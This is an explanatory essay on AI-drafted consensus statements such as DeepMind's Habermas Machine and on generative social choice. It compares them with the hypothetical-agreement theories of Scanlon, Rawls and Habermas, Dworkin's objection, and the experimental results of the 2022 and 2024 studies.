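# AI-generated consensus statements and generative social choice as stand-ins for hypothetical agreement

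## What these systems do and what is asked of them

An AI-generated consensus statement is a short text in which a language model tries to express what the members of a group can jointly endorse. The members write down their views on a question, the model drafts a statement, and the members judge it. Google DeepMind published an early system of this kind in 2022 and the best-known one, the Habermas Machine, in 2024. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. A related research programme, generative social choice, uses a model to produce a set of statements, with mathematical guarantees about how fairly the set represents a population. Both lines of work have also attracted people asking whose values AI systems should follow.

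### One round

The example below follows the procedure of the Habermas Machine study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), and uses one of its sample questions, "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" The five people, their opinions and the drafted text are fictional.

Amir, Beth, Colin, Dee and Ewan sit at their own computers and never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a paragraph of 10 to 200 words. Amir is in favour of lowering the voting age to 16 because people who work and pay tax at that age should have a say. Beth is in favour too, provided that schools teach politics properly first. Colin is against it because he thinks most 16-year-olds would copy their parents. Dee is against it because 18 marks adulthood in other matters and she sees no reason to make an exception. Ewan would try it in local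 elections to see how it works.

The language model that writes the candidate statements (the drafter) receives the question and all five paragraphs. One of its drafts reads: "We believe that young people have a real stake in political decisions and that schools should prepare them better for voting. Any change to the voting age should begin with local elections." The five participants see this draft alongside a few others. They rate how much they agree with each one and, separately, how well argued it is, then rank the statements by preference. Each participant then criticizes the winning statement, again in private. Dee might complain that it takes the change for granted. The drafter uses the criticisms to write new versions, the five rate and rank again, and finally each says whether the first winner or the revised one is better. The process takes about fifteen minutes, and the participants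 know throughout that an algorithm wrote the statements.

Professional mediators call this format a caucus. The mediator meets each party alone and then proposes something to all of them. Dee avoids the pressure of arguing with Amir face to face, but she also loses the chance to hear him out.

### The working parts

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. This ability is enough to draft crude consensus statements. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, the forerunner of the Habermas Machine, began by giving a model a question, several opinions and a line stating that a citizens' jury had debated the matter and reached a consensus. The model then wrote the consensus statement.

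Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which shifts what the model tends to write. Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned their model on drafts that participants had rated as well written. They deliberately did not select drafts for agreement, so that the model would keep producing statements with a range of stances, which they could choose among later.

Choosing among the candidate statements requires a second model, called a personalised reward model. Given the question, one person's written opinion and a candidate statement, it outputs a score predicting how much that person would agree. It is trained on pairs of statements rated by the same person, from which it learns which one someone with that opinion preferred. Earlier work had mostly trained reward models on the preferences of a single generic user. A personalised model can score the same draft differently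 for Colin and Amir based on what each wrote, so the system can estimate how much Colin would agree with a draft without asking him.

People give their actual ratings on a seven-point agreement scale, from "strongly disagree" (1) through "neutral" (4) to "strongly agree" (7). In the 2024 study, the question was "do you personally agree with this statement?". Participants also rated the policy claim itself, in this case that the voting age should be lowered, before and after the session. Dee can stay opposed to votes at 16 and still agree with the group's statement, so one rating can change without the other.

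The endorsement rate summarises the ratings of a text in one figure, commonly either the average rating or the share of people on the agreeing side of the scale. Bakker and colleagues compute the share after setting neutral answers aside. The two measures can rank statements differently. If four members give one statement a 7 and the fifth gives it a 2, its average is 6 and its share is 80 per cent. If all five give another statement a 5, its average is only 5 but its share is 100 per cent. Someone looking for the most popular text would choose the first statement, while someone looking for a text without dissenters would choose the second.

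A ranking records the order in which a person prefers the statements, not how strongly. This loses information, but it avoids assuming that Amir's 6 means the same as Dee's 6, and participants gain less by exaggerating. A social choice rule turns many rankings or ratings into one collective choice, as in an election with ranked ballots. The Habermas Machine runs such an election twice. First, the drafter produces sixteen candidate statements, the reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and the rule selects a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats this to obtain a handful of statements, the real members rank those, and the same rule selects a winner from their rankings.

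*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of query that such systems put to a model. To answer a generative query, the model writes a new statement that a given set of people would value highly. To answer a discriminative query, it predicts how much a given person would value a given statement. That person could also answer the discriminative query herself by rating the statement, and much of the argument about these systems concerns what the model's prediction is worth.

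### Summaries, compromises, group statements and slates

The word "consensus" covers several kinds of text, and a system that writes one kind well may write another badly. Here is what each might look like for the five fictional participants.

| Kind of text | Example | Test of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | Two members favour votes at 16, one of them on a condition; two oppose them; one wants a local trial. | An outsider who reads the five paragraphs finds it accurate. |
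| Compromise | Lower the voting age to 17. | Both camps give something up and can live with the result. |
| Group statement | "We believe that young people have a real stake in political decisions…" | The five members themselves endorse it. |
| Slate | One statement for votes at 16 with lessons in politics, another for staying at 18. | Each sizeable camp finds one statement that expresses its view. |

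A summary and a group statement differ in who can check them. Any careful reader can check a summary against the record of who wrote what. Bakker and colleagues point out that a consensus is instead grounded in the opinions of the particular people trying to agree, and that earlier software for summarising opinions never went back to the people whose opinions it had summarised. The only way to check a group statement is to ask the group's members whether they agree with it.

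A group statement may also contain ideas that none of the participants raised, which an accurate summary could not. The explainer *habermas machine*, on the web forum LessWrong, describes a five-person round on compulsory voting from the 2024 study. The drafted statement mainly opposed compulsion and added that the government should invest in other ways of raising turnout, which none of the five had suggested. That addition would be a mistake in a report of their opinions, but it was legitimate in a proposal to them, and the statement won the vote.

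Christopher Summerfield, one of the system's makers, resisted calling this a compromise. When an interviewer for The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024) asked whether the model simply blends everyone's views into a middle position, he said that the texts follow the majority while representing the minority strongly, so that people on the losing side feel heard. Votes at 17 would give Colin part of what he wanted, whereas a respectful sentence about his worry might give him a reason to sign but leaves the policy where the majority put it.

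A group may not stand behind a text called its "group statement". Bakker and colleagues reproduce a round on whether to ban smoking in the home. Three of the four participants opposed a ban, for reasons that ranged from privacy to the impossibility of policing it, and the fourth wanted smoking banned everywhere for the sake of public health. The drafter proposed a ban in public places but not in the home. Two participants strongly agreed with the statement and one somewhat agreed. The participant who wanted a ban everywhere somewhat disagreed, as one would expect, and rated it 3 out of 7. The average rating was 5.5 and 75 per cent of the group agreed, but that single 3 means the statement did not have everyone's endorsement.

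Even unanimous agreement can mean different things. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses "common ground" in a sense from linguistics: propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding them as deep beliefs. So the text may state shared values, or it may say that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. All five participants could give top marks to "we agree that schools should teach politics and we disagree about the voting age" because it describes their views accurately, without coming any closer to agreement on the voting age. The 2024 study similarly acknowledges that people may endorse a text because the process seemed fair to them.

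A slate avoids forcing one text on everybody. Fish and colleagues condensed 100 US residents' survey answers on abortion policy into five statements, each expressing a whole viewpoint and standing for a part of the population. A single statement on that subject would have to leave out most of what people care about. Polis, an online platform on which participants vote on one another's comments, goes further in the same direction by grouping people by their votes and showing where the groups differ. A slate or map of this sort describes what the population thinks, but it does not give an official or a company a way to decide what to do when its statements conflict.

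### The appeal of a computed agreement

Suppose someone wants AI systems to follow values that everyone affected could accept. Millions of people use these systems, they disagree about morals and politics, and they have no forum for settling their differences. Even much smaller tasks have taken a long time. Tessler and Evans's 2026 paper describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States spent 20 years reworking the formula for allocating donated kidneys through rounds of public consultation. The resulting formula weighs ten variables and won wide praise.

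Citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected group learns about an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations, are quicker but expensive and small. Summerfield explains that a table has room for only so many people, and only one can talk at a time. An AI drafter works in seconds and can take in hundreds of opinions at once. In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose that a thousand residents could deliberate at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The system would seek common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, then across the clusters. The 2024 experiments used groups of only about five.

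AI developers were already looking for a method like this. Fish and colleagues mention trials in which OpenAI and Meta sought public input on open-ended questions, such as how far an assistant like ChatGPT should adapt to its user's tastes. Voting can include many people but needs a fixed list of options, while deliberation allows open questions only in small groups. A method that seemed able to put open questions to many people would be attractive even if everyone considered it imperfect.

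According to *Habermolt* (2026), a proposal for delegating deliberation to AI representatives, systems like the Habermas Machine speed up the mediator but don't save participants time, since people must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. The obvious way to save that time is to let the model answer for them. Fish and colleagues describe the language model as a proxy that predicts a participant's preferences over any alternative, including texts nobody had thought of when the participant wrote. With only a paragraph from a participant, a reward model could score ten thousand drafts on their behalf. The same approach could be extended to people who have written nothing, by guessing their opinions from those of similar people.

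When one of these systems produces a consensus statement, nobody has yet agreed to it. The statement is a claim about what people would agree to if asked, which is close to the old idea of hypothetical agreement in moral and political philosophy. Thomas Scanlon, John Rawls and Habermas all use versions of that idea to say which principles are justified, and all of them set demanding conditions on the imagined agreement, for instance on what the parties know or how they may argue. A reward model, by contrast, learns from people as they are after fifteen minutes in an online session. According to a sample "system card" in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the Habermas Machine seeks common ground among participants and leaves the work of informing them to other systems.

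### Two questions

Endorsement may not measure acceptability to all, since a text can score well while the one person it overrules rejects it, as the smoking round shows. Melanie Garson, who works on conflict resolution at University College London, raised the related worry in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2024) that some minorities may be too small to influence a group statement and yet bear the brunt of its consequences. An agreement scale does not measure those burdens. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes to a critic named Volpe the more basic objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with what Habermas wanted from deliberation. Still, the participants actually read the texts and said that they agreed, which philosophers' imagined contractors have not done.

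Using the output to fix the values of AI systems would go well beyond what the Habermas Machine's developers claim for it. Their 2026 paper treats the machine's statements as proposals that the people concerned can criticize and reject, and says the system is not intended to produce binding policy by itself. Values built into a widely used AI system would in practice bind many people who never saw a draft, and the drafter would itself be an AI system.

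Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. "Be honest and respect people's choices" might be acceptable to everyone and still give an assistant no guidance when a user asks for help with something that harms only the user. A minority might have real objections to a more specific rule that is still the best one available, as is the case with most legislation.

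## Hypothetical agreement in Scanlon, Rawls and Habermas

An argument from hypothetical agreement defends a principle by claiming that people would accept it under certain conditions, whether or not anyone ever has. The conditions matter because people might agree to an unfair rule if they were misinformed, frightened or outnumbered. Scanlon, Rawls and Habermas set conditions that differ enough for a group statement to meet one philosopher's standard and fail another's.

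### Scanlon: principles that no one could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. The full definition, quoted in Everson's *A Unified Moral Terrain?* (2007), adds that the principles are for "the general regulation of behaviour" and that people consider them "as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". So these people know the facts and nobody is coercing them. Each is also looking for principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject.

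Without that shared aim, anyone stubborn enough would have a veto. Scanlon (2025) makes this point in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* by contrasting his view with Gerald Gaus's. Gaus requires that every citizen have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a rule to having no rule on the matter. If one citizen thinks that some people don't deserve help, no duty to help them can pass Gaus's test. Scanlon's test requires that citizen to weigh the burden the duty would place on him against the burden its absence would place on them, and his low opinion of them doesn't count as a burden.

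Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, require an objection to be personal, individual and generic. If a principle permits smoking in a shared home, a resident with asthma can object to it because of what it would do to her, and her objection applies to anyone in her position. A neighbour who simply finds smoking vulgar has no such personal objection. A health official who cites the national cost of lung disease is arguing from a total, not from any individual's complaint.

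Scanlon weighs people's objections to principles, and to the lives they would lead under them, rather than to single acts. The British philosopher Derek Parfit challenged him with a case in which Grey could give an organ to White. Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more. If only those years count, White has the stronger complaint, and Grey must give up the organ. Scanlon replies that this leaves out most of a principle's effects. Under a rule that gives each organ to whoever would benefit most, White could not count on keeping it either, since someone with a greater need might come along. Everyone is a possible donor as well as a possible recipient, and has reason to want secure possession of their own organs. He concludes that White does not have sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets Grey refuse, though he grants that others may dispute this.

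Complaints also don't add up the way quantities of welfare do. In one of Scanlon's examples, a television technician is in great pain, and relieving it would mean interrupting a match that many people are watching. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pain counts for 1,000 units and each viewer's annoyance for a hundredth of a unit. With a million viewers, the annoyance totals 10,000 units, so someone who added up welfare would keep the match on. Scanlon's original view avoided this result by comparing complaints in pairs, and the technician's complaint is much stronger than that of any single viewer.

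The pairwise method does not adequately account for the number of people affected. Suppose the tide is rising and a rescuer can reach either Pia, alone on one rock, or Quentin and Rosa on another. Each has the same complaint about being left to drown, so comparing them in pairs produces a tie however many people are on the second rock. Scanlon had offered a tie-breaking argument for saving the two, but the philosopher Michael Otsuka pointed out that it did not show that either Quentin or Rosa had a sufficient reason of their own to object.

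In 2025 Scanlon gave up the pairwise comparison. Suppose a rescuer can save either Pia or both Quentin and Rosa. If Pia wants to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the other two, she has to consider both Quentin's reason to live and Rosa's, much as a father deciding whether to leave work early counts both his wife's request and his daughter's. Quentin's reason offsets Pia's, and Rosa's is left over, so Pia's rejection would be unreasonable. If Quentin instead objects to a principle that lets the rescuer save Pia, Rosa's presence doesn't make his reason any stronger. But rejecting that principle would also save Rosa, so her reason offsets Pia's, and nothing is left to weigh against Quentin's.

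The number of people affected can therefore change how burdensome it is to uphold an objection, but the objection itself must still belong to one person. A million viewers cannot combine their annoyance into one complaint. Scanlon also thinks their numbers do not make the technician's complaint too burdensome to uphold, because we do not have to take a stranger's momentary enjoyment into account when deciding whether to relieve someone's great pain. He concedes that this judgement about relevance is broadly a moral one, and he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many small burdens outweigh a few large ones.

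That concession matters because Thomas Nagel warned, in his review of Scanlon's book, that the method succeeds only if it doesn't quietly rely on the moral principles it is supposed to support. Scanlon answers that "reasonable" is not in itself a moral word and just means having sufficient reason, given a specified range of considerations. He seems right about the word, but his answer leaves the method less independent of those principles than it first appeared, since somebody must still judge which considerations belong in the range.

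### Rawls: the original position and the overlapping consensus

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles should govern a society's main institutions. He imagined people choosing these principles in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that temporarily hides from each person her own talents, tastes and convictions. They choose out of self-interest, but the veil stops them from favouring themselves.

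*The Original Position*, Ronald Dworkin's critical essay of 1973, summarises the two principles that Rawls thought people in the original position would choose. Everyone has the largest political liberty compatible with the same liberty for all, and inequalities in power, wealth and income may exist only if they benefit the worst-off. An example shows the reasoning behind the second principle. A society has three equally common positions, whose holders would score 20, 12 and 1 on some measure of how well life goes under one arrangement, and 10, 9 and 8 under another. A gambler might choose the first for its higher average, 11 against 9. Rawls thought that people who could not know where they would end up, and who would have to live with the result, would choose the second to avoid the risk of scoring 1.

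Nobody behind the veil knows anything that would set her apart from the others, so all of them reason alike. As Dworkin observes, it then makes no difference whether each party has a veto, or even whether there is more than one party, so a single person could work out the agreement alone.

Rawls's later work added a different kind of agreement. *Political Liberalism* (1993) starts from the fact that citizens of a free society go on disagreeing about religion, morals and the good life. Rawls called their outlooks on these matters comprehensive doctrines. He considered citizens reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, and accept that conscientious people can reach different conclusions. An overlapping consensus exists when people with different reasonable doctrines all support the same political conception of justice, each for moral reasons that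 their own doctrine provides. For example, one citizen may support freedom of religion because she believes forced faith is worthless, and another because he thinks people should direct their own lives.

Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps because it can't win. His example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each faith held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If either side had gained the upper hand, it would have had no reason to keep tolerating the other. In an overlapping consensus, people keep their commitment even if their own group grows strong enough to abandon it. The same people might sign the same text in either case.

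Rawls also rejected looking for such a consensus by surveying the doctrines people currently hold and striking a balance among them. He wanted to work out the conception of justice first, from ideas in the public culture of a democracy, and then ask whether the various doctrines could support it. An AI system that drafts a consensus statement from a group's written opinions reverses this order.

### Habermas: agreement in real discourse

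Habermas thought such exercises gave philosophers a job that belongs to citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* entry recounts his complaint that Rawls designed the basic norms of a society "on the drafting table" and then checked society against them. Habermas wanted the people who would live under a norm to test it together in what he called discourse. He used the word narrowly, for argument in which people try to convince one another with reasons after an everyday understanding has broken down.

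Habermas sets the standard with two principles. Under the discourse principle (D), in its later wording, a norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. This covers legal as well as moral norms. The universalisation principle (U) is the test for moral norms. Under (U), a norm is valid if and only if all concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that everyone's following it would have for each individual's interests and values. According to *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, a rational discourse counts as a moral one only if all its participants treat whether everyone could accept those effects as the question that decides a norm's validity.

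Habermas borrowed a list of sample rules for discourse from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Under these rules, anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. No one may use coercion to stop others from exercising these rights. The only force left should be the "unforced force of the better argument".

Habermas reworked Immanuel Kant's moral theory to require real discussion. Kant told a person to ask whether she could will her own rule of action to be a universal law, which she can do alone. Habermas told her to submit the rule to everyone else, because she may be wrong about what other people need and they can correct her. Habermas (1998) wrote that agreement depends both on each individual's own "yes" or "no", for which there is no substitute, and on everyone overcoming an egocentric perspective. A person therefore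 does not meet the standard if she votes only for what suits her or if somebody else supplies her answer.

Habermas first hoped to derive his universalization principle (U) logically from the rules of discourse and a weak idea of what it is to justify a norm. Almost none of his readers think the derivation works, and he later presented (U) as a hypothesis. There is also a practical problem, because a norm may affect millions of people, including some not yet born, who cannot all join a conversation. Habermas therefore allowed "advocatory" discourses, in which participants imagine themselves in the place of those who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that in the extreme case, where two people speak for everyone, their discussion differs little from one person's thought experiment.

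I think the requirement still has some force, because two people who speak for everyone can at least contradict each other, and twenty from different backgrounds will catch more mistakes. But for any rule with wide effects, the difference between real and imagined agreement is a matter of degree.

### Four points of comparison

Rawls needs two rows, since the agreement behind the veil and the later consensus differ on every point.

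| Standard | Who must agree | Under what conditions | For what reasons | Must it take place? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanlon's reasonable rejection | Each person in any position that the principle affects | Informed, unforced, and seeking principles that others could not reasonably reject | Each person's own reasons, weighed against everyone else's | No |
| Rawls's original position | Parties who cannot tell themselves apart, so in effect one chooser | Ignorance of one's own talents, tastes and place in society | Rational self-interest | No |
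| Rawls's overlapping consensus | Citizens who hold different reasonable doctrines | Free institutions, with full knowledge of one's own convictions | Moral reasons, which may differ from one doctrine to the next | Yes, if the society is to be stable, though the case for the principles comes first |
| Habermas's discourse principles | Everyone whom the norm might affect | Open argument without coercion | Reasons that convince all participants, including the effects on each person's interests | Yes, with advocates speaking for those who cannot attend |

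Habermas and the later Rawls differ most in the column on reasons. Rawls accepted that citizens could support the same principle on different grounds, whereas Habermas wanted the participants in a moral discourse to end up convinced by the same arguments.

The voting-age example shows why the first column matters. Suppose that all five fictional participants are over 18 and unanimously endorse a statement in favour of keeping the voting age where it is. This rule excludes 16- and 17-year-olds. On Scanlon's test, their reasons count in full even though none of them was in the session. Habermas would want them in the discussion, or at least someone to argue on their behalf. The five participants' high ratings therefore don't show that the rule meets either standard.

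### Dworkin's objection

Dworkin's objection to Rawls is the best-known challenge to the idea that an agreement no one has made should matter. He argued that an actual contract is itself a strong reason why it is fair to hold someone to its terms, even if she misjudged her interests when she signed. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, is not a pale version of an actual one but "no contract at all".

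Ronald Dworkin imagined a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is missing a card. One player proposes abandoning the hand, but another refuses because he is about to win. The first could reply that the other would have agreed to this solution before the game. That may well be true, but he never did agree, so the reply doesn't commit him to anything. Its point is that abandoning the hand is so plainly fair that only someone who stood to gain from playing on would object, and that argument works equally well without any mention of an agreement.

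Sometimes the fact that a person would have agreed to something gives no argument for holding him to it. Suppose that on Monday Dworkin would have sold a painting for $100 because he did not know its value, and on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin thought the same objection applied to the original position. A choice may have been in someone's interest given what she knew at the time, like a bet at good odds on a horse that later stumbles, but that does not mean others may hold her to it once she knows more. The principles that look best from behind the veil of ignorance will leave some people worse off than other principles would have, and those people can ask why a choice made in ignorance should govern them now.

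The usual reply concedes that hypothetical agreement creates no obligation and treats it as a way of finding and organising reasons. Rawls had already replied in this way in a passage of *A Theory of Justice* that Dworkin quotes, saying that the conditions built into the original position are ones that we do in fact accept, or that philosophical reflection might persuade us to accept. If we think that a person's inherited wealth should not influence which principles are just, a choice made in ignorance of one's wealth shows us what follows from that belief. Scanlon goes further and somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" for his view that principles must be justifiable to each person they affect, because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks morality rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles.

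I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but once the reasons provide the justification, saying "they would have agreed" adds nothing to them, as with the poker players. Anyone answering a critic who disputes those reasons has to defend them. On Dworkin's own reading, the device of a contract still contributes a veto for each party. A theory that aimed only at some overall goal, such as the highest average welfare, would have no use for individual vetoes, so the idea of a contract makes sense within a theory that starts from the rights of individuals.

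The legal philosopher Liam Murphy objects to another part of Scanlon's test, which asks what life would be like if people generally accepted a principle. He argues that real legislators can reasonably think this way because enforcement secures a high level of compliance, but a person deciding what to do has no reason to assume that others will go along. Scanlon partly answers this objection in his 2025 paper, arguing that when no norm against some kind of pollution exists yet, a person must make some effort to get one established as well as abstain from polluting.

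Dworkin gives the example of a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding and gives him a transfusion. If the man would have consented, that helps to justify the transfusion, because it shows what he wanted at that time and in those circumstances. A personalised reward model's prediction of how a participant would rate a statement today, knowing what she knows, might have some of the same force. A prediction of how she would rate it if she were better informed or more impartial does not show what she wants. It has to rest on reasons that she is entitled to hear.

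### What a system would have to measure

These systems already collect endorsement ratings, but the standards of Scanlon, Rawls and Habermas require other data. A later section discusses how far the ratings can serve Scanlon's test.

For Scanlon, a system would need a set of rival principles and the positions people would occupy under each, whether or not anyone in those positions took part. It would also need the reasons a person in each position would have for objecting, and a judgement of whether one person's reason is sufficient given all the others. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues show what part of this might look like in a formal model of household decisions. Their framework records how strongly each person thinks each relevant fact promotes or violates each value. Facts that matter enough become arguments for or against an action, and the outcome depends on which arguments outweigh which.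 The number of people who share a reason makes no difference, as in the view Scanlon abandoned in 2025. Even a version that allowed for numbers would need some source for the weights, and Scanlon himself says the judgements become unclear at that point.

Rawls's original position requires little information about people's opinions, because the veil of ignorance excludes most of them. A system would have to estimate how people in each social position, especially the worst-off, would fare under each set of principles, and then work out which set someone who might end up in any of those positions would prefer. The only thing it could usefully ask people is whether they accept the conditions of the choice as fair.

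To detect an overlapping consensus, a system would have to record why people endorse a statement and whether they would keep endorsing it if their side became stronger. Suppose Dee opposes votes at 16 but agrees to local trials. The system could ask her whether she would still agree if opponents of the change held 80 per cent of the seats in parliament. A "no" would suggest that she had agreed only because of the current balance of power. Her answer would be a guess about herself, so it would be better to ask her again after an election had changed that balance.

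Habermas's standard is the hardest to measure from a finished text, because it applies to how people reached their agreement. Testing it would require records of which people affected by the norm were missing, whether participants could raise new points and challenge one another's claims, and whether they changed their minds because of an argument or for some other reason. In the Habermas Machine's caucus format, participants cannot challenge one another. For this reason, Volpe questions what kind of agreement such a procedure yields in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*.

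## The Habermas Machine and its experiments

Researchers at Google DeepMind first tested the main ideas behind the Habermas Machine in a simpler system. A drafter wrote the candidate statements and a personalised reward model helped to choose among them, but there were no written critiques and no election.

### The 2022 forerunner

Bakker and colleagues needed many questions on which reasonable people in the United Kingdom disagree, such as whether to renationalise the railways. They wrote 152 by hand and had Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, produce thousands more in the same style. After they removed questions likely to draw extremist or discriminatory answers, 2,922 remained. They sorted these by topic and kept some topics out of the training so that they could later test the system on them.

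In total, 3,211 people took part in 746 groups. The researchers ran the training loop twice. Each time, the drafter wrote statements and every participant rated six of them for agreement and quality. The researchers then fine-tuned the drafter on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7, and trained the reward model on the agreement ratings, which gave up to fifteen pairs of statements per person. They excluded ties and people whose ratings of the same statement differed too much when they saw it a second time.

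To pick one of sixteen drafts, the system has to combine the predicted scores of all the members into one number. Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted agreement scores of the n members, and α sets how much the formula penalises inequality between them. When α is 0, W is the plain average. As α rises, low scores pull W down further, and in the limit only the least satisfied member counts. Economists call that extreme "Rawlsian", after the priority Rawls gave to the worst-off. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and W is the geometric mean instead.

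In the earlier example of endorsement rates, four members score statement A at 7 and the fifth scores it at 2, while all five score statement B at 5.

| α | W for statement A | W for statement B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (average) | 6.00 | 5.00 | A |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 5.45 | 5.00 | A |
| 2 | 4.67 | 5.00 | B |
| Infinity (lowest score) | 2.00 | 5.00 | B |

In theory, the choice of α determines whether one unhappy member can keep a draft from being chosen. In the experiment, it made no reliable difference. Drafts chosen for the highest average rating and drafts chosen for the highest minimum got similar ratings, both on average and from the most dissatisfied member. The researchers note that the drafts chosen by average already raised the lowest rating compared with simpler systems. The sixteen drafts, all from one model, may also be so alike that the formulas rarely pick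 different ones, in which case the result is little evidence of what would happen with more varied drafts.

In more than 70 per cent of comparisons, the full system beat versions of Chinchilla that were prompted but not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning accounted for most of that gain. In the statistical model of the agreement ratings, the coefficient was 0.40 for replacing a prompted model with the fine-tuned drafter and 0.12 for then having the reward model choose among sixteen drafts.

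About half the rounds were divisive, meaning that the group had members on both sides of the policy question. In 40.8 per cent of these, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

Bakker and colleagues also compared the drafts with the participants' own paragraphs. Participants preferred their favourite draft to their favourite paragraph by another group member 65 per cent of the time, or 59.5 per cent on topics held back from training. The comparison favours the machine, because participants were giving their own opinions and nobody had asked them to speak for the group.

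Another test bears more directly on whether these statements express an agreement among particular people. For some drafts, the researchers left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group, then asked everyone to rate the result. The members left out agreed with the statement less, by 0.47 of a point on the seven-point scale, but rated the quality of the writing about the same as the others did. So the drafter was using what the members had written, and people could tell from the content when it had not used theirs. But the drop was modest. Much of the support for a statement seems to come from its general reasonableness or from views the group already shared, and a person whom nobody consulted might agree with it almost as readily.

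The researchers said they did not know exactly why people preferred the system's statements. The statements also got more top marks for quality, so they may simply have been better written. But participants may equally have given high marks for quality to statements they agreed with.

### How the 2024 system builds a statement

For the Habermas Machine, the team kept Chinchilla and the division of labour between two models. It now trained the reward model on people's rankings of several statements, replaced the welfare formula with an election and added a stage of criticism.

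A round follows the steps of the voting-age example, with a simulated election before each real one. The drafter, a fine-tuned copy of Chinchilla, can write any number of candidate statements. Tessler and colleagues (2026) give 32 as an example. The reward model scores every candidate once for each member, which gives a predicted ranking for that member. The Schulze method, a rule for elections with ranked ballots, then picks the winner from these rankings.

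Participants see four finalists at each of the two stages. For the revision, the drafter uses the original opinions, the winning statement and the critiques.

The simulated election eliminates most drafts before the group members see any. With 32 drafts and five members, the reward model predicts 160 judgements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the machine as inferring which statements people like, where other systems ask them. If the reward model misjudges one member, a draft that all five would have loved can be eliminated without anyone knowing.

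Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which accounted for its high ratings. The simulated election contributed most, whereas in the 2022 result fine-tuning the drafter had contributed more than choosing among its drafts. Tessler and colleagues' reward model, though small and dated, also predicted people's preferences better than a much larger off-the-shelf language model, which had not been trained on thousands of rankings by people doing the same task. A similar machine built from a general-purpose chatbot therefore may not predict people's preferences as well.

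To vary the candidates, the team only prevented the drafter from offering the same text twice. If no draft expresses Colin's worry that most 16-year-olds would copy their parents, the winning statement won't either, however accurate the predictions and whatever the voting rule. He would have to raise it again in his critique.

### Against human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and paid a mediator for each to read the members' opinions and write a group statement. The members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased.

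The machine's lead of 56 to 44 is real but narrow. If each of five members independently had a 56 per cent chance of preferring the machine's text, a majority would prefer it about 61 per cent of the time and the human's text the other 39 per cent.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. According to Data Phoenix's newsletter article *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*, the researchers put people in groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators also received no criticism of their text and did not revise it. The experiment therefore compares the machine with an ordinary person making one attempt at an unfamiliar job. A trained mediator who could ask the parties questions and revise a draft might do much better.

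The statements also differed in length, and people may think a longer text is more thoughtful. Data Phoenix reports that people still preferred the machine's statements when the researchers controlled for length. This rules out length alone as the explanation, but the control cannot fully separate length from content, because a text that covers more of what the members wrote will usually be longer.

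The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg doubted the ratings for a different reason, in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argued that people may trust the machine because they think it is objective, and that this belief may come from misunderstanding its design. Someone who hears that an algorithm chose the winning draft through an election could easily suppose that the result is neutral, although people chose the voting rule and the texts that trained the drafter. Such a belief would affect the ratings for bias most. It would help to measure this effect by showing the same text to some people as a machine's work and to others as a human mediator's.

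Tessler and Evans's 2026 paper bases the case for the machine on speed and scale, not on its narrow lead over people. It stresses that the machine took seconds where the mediators took several minutes, and that five opinions are about as many as a person can handle well. With a hundred opinions, nobody could judge the machine's statement by comparing it with a human mediator's.

### What the critiques added

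Members chose the revised winning statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. This margin is wider than the machine's lead over the human mediators, which suggests that the criticism stage matters more than the quality of the first draft.

People may favour a revised statement because they have put more work into it by the end of a round, or because they assume that revision improves a text. As a control, the team had some groups go through the same steps but withheld their critiques from the machine when it revised the statement. In their 2026 account, Tessler and colleagues say that the extra approval for revised statements remained after accounting for the time and effort people had spent.

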